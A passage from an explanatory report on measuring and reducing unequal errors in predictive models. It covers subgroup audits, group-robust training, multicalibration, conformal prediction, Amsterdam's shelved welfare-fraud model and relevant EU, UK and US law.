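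The audit beat the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios, by 0.17 to 0.35. One scenario, which kept whole hospitals separate, had no clear winner because most of the affected patients were in pockets too small to test. The audit lost in the remaining scenario, where risk was high at both extremes of a measurement but the error affected only one. Its pockets mixed people from both extremes, and a method that had learned from the model's errors did better.

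In a second series, the planted error affected everyone in part of the data, regardless of group. The audit won 12 of 15 scenarios when the errors were small but only 8 when they were large. It did badly when the error depended on an input unrelated to the outcome, because the forest makes little use of such inputs. For example, a model might misread images from one brand of scanner, even though the brand is unrelated to who is ill.

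False alarm rates were mostly around 5% or lower, but reached 9% in one test where the records came from 150 units, such as hospitals, of unequal size. The comparisons cover only the grouping step, so they don't show that the audit outperforms other researchers' complete systems.

#### What small groups hide

Modenesi and colleagues also audited APACHE IVa, a score that predicts whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. It predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, and 8.1% did. Much of the error was in a low-risk group containing half of the patients, where the predicted death rate was 5.4% and the actual rate was 2.4%.

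The audit provided much less evidence about race. Only two pockets had enough data to compare Black and White patients, and neither showed a clear gap. The researchers couldn't compare Hispanic and White patients at all, because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in about four hospitals. An audit like this should report "no gap found" and "too few people to tell" separately, since a hospital could easily mistake the second for the first.

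### Why a flawed label passes a flawed model

Every check so far compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it can't detect errors in the records. It can even favour the worse of two models. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed 16% of the first group and 10% of the second. A model that predicted 16% and 10% would pass the audit. A better model that predicted 20% for both groups would fail, because it would appear to exaggerate the second group's risk.

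Auditors need a better record, such as the data on illness that Modenesi and colleagues used for the hospital programme. If none exists, someone has to create one, for instance by testing the blood of a random sample of patients or asking several experts to relabel a sample of X-rays.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error. Worst-group training instead minimises the error of whichever group has the highest. A common method, group distributionally robust optimization, gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

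1. Measure the model's current error on each group.
2. Increase the weights of groups with high errors, using new weight = old weight × e^(step size × error), then rescale the weights to add up to one.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted error.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested training models to minimise error on the worst-performing group. At first the method barely helped large networks. They had memorised the training data, so every group's training error was already close to zero and there was little left to reduce. The method worked once the researchers limited memorisation, either by penalising large model weights more heavily or by stopping training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

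As in the tests by Jones and colleagues, the method needs a group label for every training example, and somebody must choose the groups in advance. It can also be costly when one model can't fit everyone. In the earlier example, a model had to give everyone the same risk estimate, c, although the true risk was 20% for the majority and 60% for the minority. Including noise, the squared errors are:

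majority error = 0.16 + (c − 0.2)²

minority error = 0.24 + (c − 0.6)²

Ordinary training produces a prediction of 0.22, with an error of 0.16 for the majority and 0.38 for the minority. Worst-group training produces a prediction of 0.50, with an error of 0.25 for both groups. This helps the minority, but the model now predicts two and a half times the majority's true risk. The prediction is above 0.40, the midpoint between the two groups' true risks, because the minority's outcomes are noisier and the method counts unavoidable noise like any other error.

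### Multicalibration

A model is multicalibrated if its scores are calibrated within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. Among women, Black people and Black women alike, 30% of those with a score of 30% should have the outcome. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), along with a way to achieve it:

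1. Sort the predictions into bins.
2. Look for a group and a bin where the average prediction differs from the actual rate by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Shift those predictions to remove the difference.
4. Repeat until no such combination remains.

The corrections must be repeated because raising the scores of Black women also changes the averages for women and for Black people. The process must eventually end because each correction reduces the average squared error. If predictions for a share w of the population are too low by g on average, correcting them reduces that error by w × g². For 1% of people and a gap of 5 percentage points, the reduction is 0.000025. The average squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 40,000 such corrections.

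That guarantee applies to the data used for the corrections, and small samples can make it misleading. Hansen and colleagues therefore tested how much multicalibration helps in practice, running the algorithms more than 40,000 times on tables of data about people and over 1,700 times on images and text. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 groups and measured the smoothed calibration error of the group where it was highest. The table shows results for a US health survey with about 10,000 records.

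| Starting model | Worst-group error, uncorrected | After isotonic regression | After multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 points | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 points | 21.8 | 10.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 points | 12.2 | 10.4 |

Isotonic regression, a much simpler correction that ignores groups, replaces each score with the actual outcome rate among people with similar scores, while keeping the scores in order. The multicalibration results are identical for all three models, presumably because the best setting reserved all the data for corrections and left none for training the original model.

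Multicalibration greatly helped the two older kinds of model, which started out badly calibrated, but not the neural network, whose accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%. Simple neural networks also gained little or nothing on most of the other tabular datasets, though mortgage records were an exception.

The results were better for larger image and text models. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests, including from 7 points to 2 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. But isotonic regression also helped in four of the six. On online comments, isotonic regression reduced the worst group's error from 6.0 points to 3.2, while multicalibration reduced it to 4.3.

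Multicalibration needs examples the model hasn't trained on, which leaves fewer for training. It also has many settings, most of which don't help, and trying them can take hours. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the way the algorithms repeatedly round predictions into bins. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a standard correction first and checking whether the error is already acceptable in the group where it is highest.

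### Recalibration by group or language

If there are only a few groups, a developer can correct a model's confidence separately for each one. Du and colleagues did this for languages using temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single number. With 500 labelled questions per language, they reduced ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English adjustment for other languages overcorrected and left the models underconfident by 2.1 points. For two of the 25 models, no single adjustment helped.

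They also tested how many examples it takes to choose a new confidence threshold. With a target of 95% accuracy among accepted answers, 50 examples per language gave 93.7% on new questions, 200 gave 94.7% and 500 gave 94.9%. Labeling this many examples takes little work compared with training a model, although for some languages even a few hundred reliable labels may be hard to find.

Shen, Szeto and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, tried to avoid needing extra labels. They had GPT-4o-mini classify medical images after seeing four examples. They also measured its bias towards one answer by asking it a question without an image, such as whether "an arbitrary fundus of a male" (the back of the eye) shows glaucoma. They assumed that an unbiased model would answer 50% yes and 50% no, and corrected its scores accordingly. They repeated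 this for each sex and age group, but moved extreme group corrections back towards the overall correction.

The method reduced both the overall calibration error and the gaps between groups on images of eyes, skin and lungs. But the 50% assumption is doubtful, because glaucoma is much more common in older people. A model that gave a higher risk for an unseen older patient would be right, but the correction would treat the higher estimate as bias.

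### Giving a set of answers

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. In a simple version:

1. Take people whose true answers are known, and record the probability the model gave to each true answer.
2. Find the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach, say 12%.
3. For a new person, return every answer to which the model gives at least 12%.

If the new people come from the same population, about 90% of the sets will contain the right answer, even if the model is badly calibrated. A poor model returns larger sets. Researchers call this 90% "coverage", but "hit rate" is clearer here because "coverage" means something different for a system that abstains.

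The guarantee covers only the average hit rate. It would still hold if the hit rate were 91% for a group making up 95% of people and 71% for the remaining 5%. Rafe and Das tested this with their survey data on Americans' views of AI. With their best model, the overall hit rate was 90.5%, but it ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education.

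Setting a separate cut-off for each group raised the hit rate for Black college graduates to 92.5%, but their sets grew by an average of 0.44 answers, with only five answers possible. The average gap between the best and worst groups in each test widened slightly, from 13.5 points to 14.7. Some cut-offs were unstable because they depended on as few as 32 people. Moving each group's cut-off part of the way back towards the common one avoided most of the damage but barely narrowed the original gap.

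The true gaps are probably smaller than these. With test groups this small, a gap of roughly 10 points between the best and worst of 12 groups would appear by chance. Even the 86.7% could be due to chance, because the survey included only 151 Black college graduates. The experiment is better evidence that group-specific cut-offs are unreliable in small samples than that the common cut-off was unfair to a particular group.

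### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

Abstention can delay decisions for some people without correcting confident errors about others. Suppose a lender's staff review every application with a low-confidence prediction. If they review 10% of majority applications and 30% of minority applications, because minority applicants have thinner credit files, minority applicants will be three times as likely to face a delay and depend on one loan officer's judgement.

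In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that lenders and courts should show uncertain predictions with a clear warning instead of withholding them, an approach they call selective friction. The prediction would appear next to a yellow flag that staff would be trained to recognize as a warning. Everyone would go through the same process, and the decision-maker would still see a prediction that may be informative.

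Their argument is partly legal. Like EU law, the UK's Equality Act requires justification for a neutral rule that disadvantages people of one race or sex. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but a lender that withholds predictions would have to explain why it didn't choose a less harmful option, such as recalibrating the model or adding warnings. The researchers therefore think warnings are easier to defend, though not automatically lawful.

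Warnings could also harm the people they are meant to protect. Sargeant and colleagues worry most that a lender will see a warning and refuse a loan that the model tentatively recommended approving. If minority applicants are flagged more often, they will face this risk more often. Staff may also ignore warnings that appear constantly. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required written warnings on COMPAS reports, but critics doubted that judges could do much with them.

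Little direct evidence shows which approach leads to better decisions. Sargeant and colleagues use hypothetical cases and call for experiments. To show that lenders' overrides rarely help, they cite a 2023 paper by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, but that paper is about bail judges. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Whether a warning helps may therefore depend heavily on who receives it.

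### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to follow good practice when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The model used 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened, based on the city's code and results.

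For the original model, different measures of fairness pointed in opposite directions:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

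The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of investigations evenly. An investigation can be distressing, since investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. When the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones.

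The City of Amsterdam then reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones among applications that had needed investigation, and did the reverse among those that had not. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared on the same recent applications. The city stated in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

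From June to August 2023, the city used the model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations, and the share that found a problem was barely higher than before. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

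#### Why the correction failed

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. That mismatch could explain why the model flagged too many people, a problem that a higher threshold would have reduced, but not why the bias changed direction. Perhaps the reweighting fitted the applicants of 2021 and 2022, and the applicants of 2023 were different. Chance may also have contributed, since a three-month pilot includes few people from some groups.

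Even before the pilot, reweighting by nationality had made other disparities worse. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap. It also widened the difference between groups in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, but the impossibility proofs don't rule out using better information to reduce several gaps together.

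### What the law requires

The European Union's main testing duties are set out in the AI Act but do not yet apply. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that the act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for bias and take steps to correct it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. The act does not set a maximum gap in error rates between groups.

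These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

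Testing for unequal errors by race usually requires data about race, which European law protects closely. The amended AI Act lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. One condition, set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, is that providers could not do this well enough with other data, including synthetic data.

Public bodies in the UK already have a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues say the duty applies when a public body buys a system and continues while it is in use. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to test, although they can still be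 liable for discrimination.

A separate UK law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, made it easier to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. Most such decisions are now allowed if people can get information, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The rules are stricter when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from screening candidates with AI unless the tool has had a bias audit. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, not how often it is wrong about them, so it can miss a tool that selects equal shares of two groups but chooses much less accurately in one. Federal law also limits how employers can correct unequal errors. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans them from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or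 sex.

### The case for not predicting

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that some systems should not be used at all. They examined eight uses of machine learning to predict people's futures and make consequential decisions about them. They concluded that all eight had the same problems, including labels that don't match the real goal, unequal errors, and predictions that people find difficult to contest. They argue that redesigning the systems would not easily solve these problems.

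On this view, an organisation should show that prediction beats a simpler policy before it starts correcting a model's bias. Amsterdam's model would have failed that test on performance alone. Instead of predicting, an organisation can sometimes measure what it wants to know, as when a clinic offers everyone a blood test. In other cases it can make a bad outcome less likely. A court worried about missed hearings can send reminders, and a benefits office can simplify a form that many people fill in wrongly.

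When an agency can't check everyone, it can choose people at random. If it checks 10% of applications, every honest applicant has the same 10% chance of an unnecessary investigation, whatever their group. But random checks are inefficient. If 7% of applications contain a serious error, 93% of the checks will find no serious error, and the agency will miss nine-tenths of the errors. The results do give an unbiased estimate of how common errors are in each group, which records of past suspicions can't provide.

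The argument is weaker where predictions are good and the result is help instead of punishment. A clinic that can't afford to test everyone for diabetes still has to choose whom to test, even without a risk model. Human judgement can also be unfair. Before the Smart Check model, Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and shelving it did not change that.
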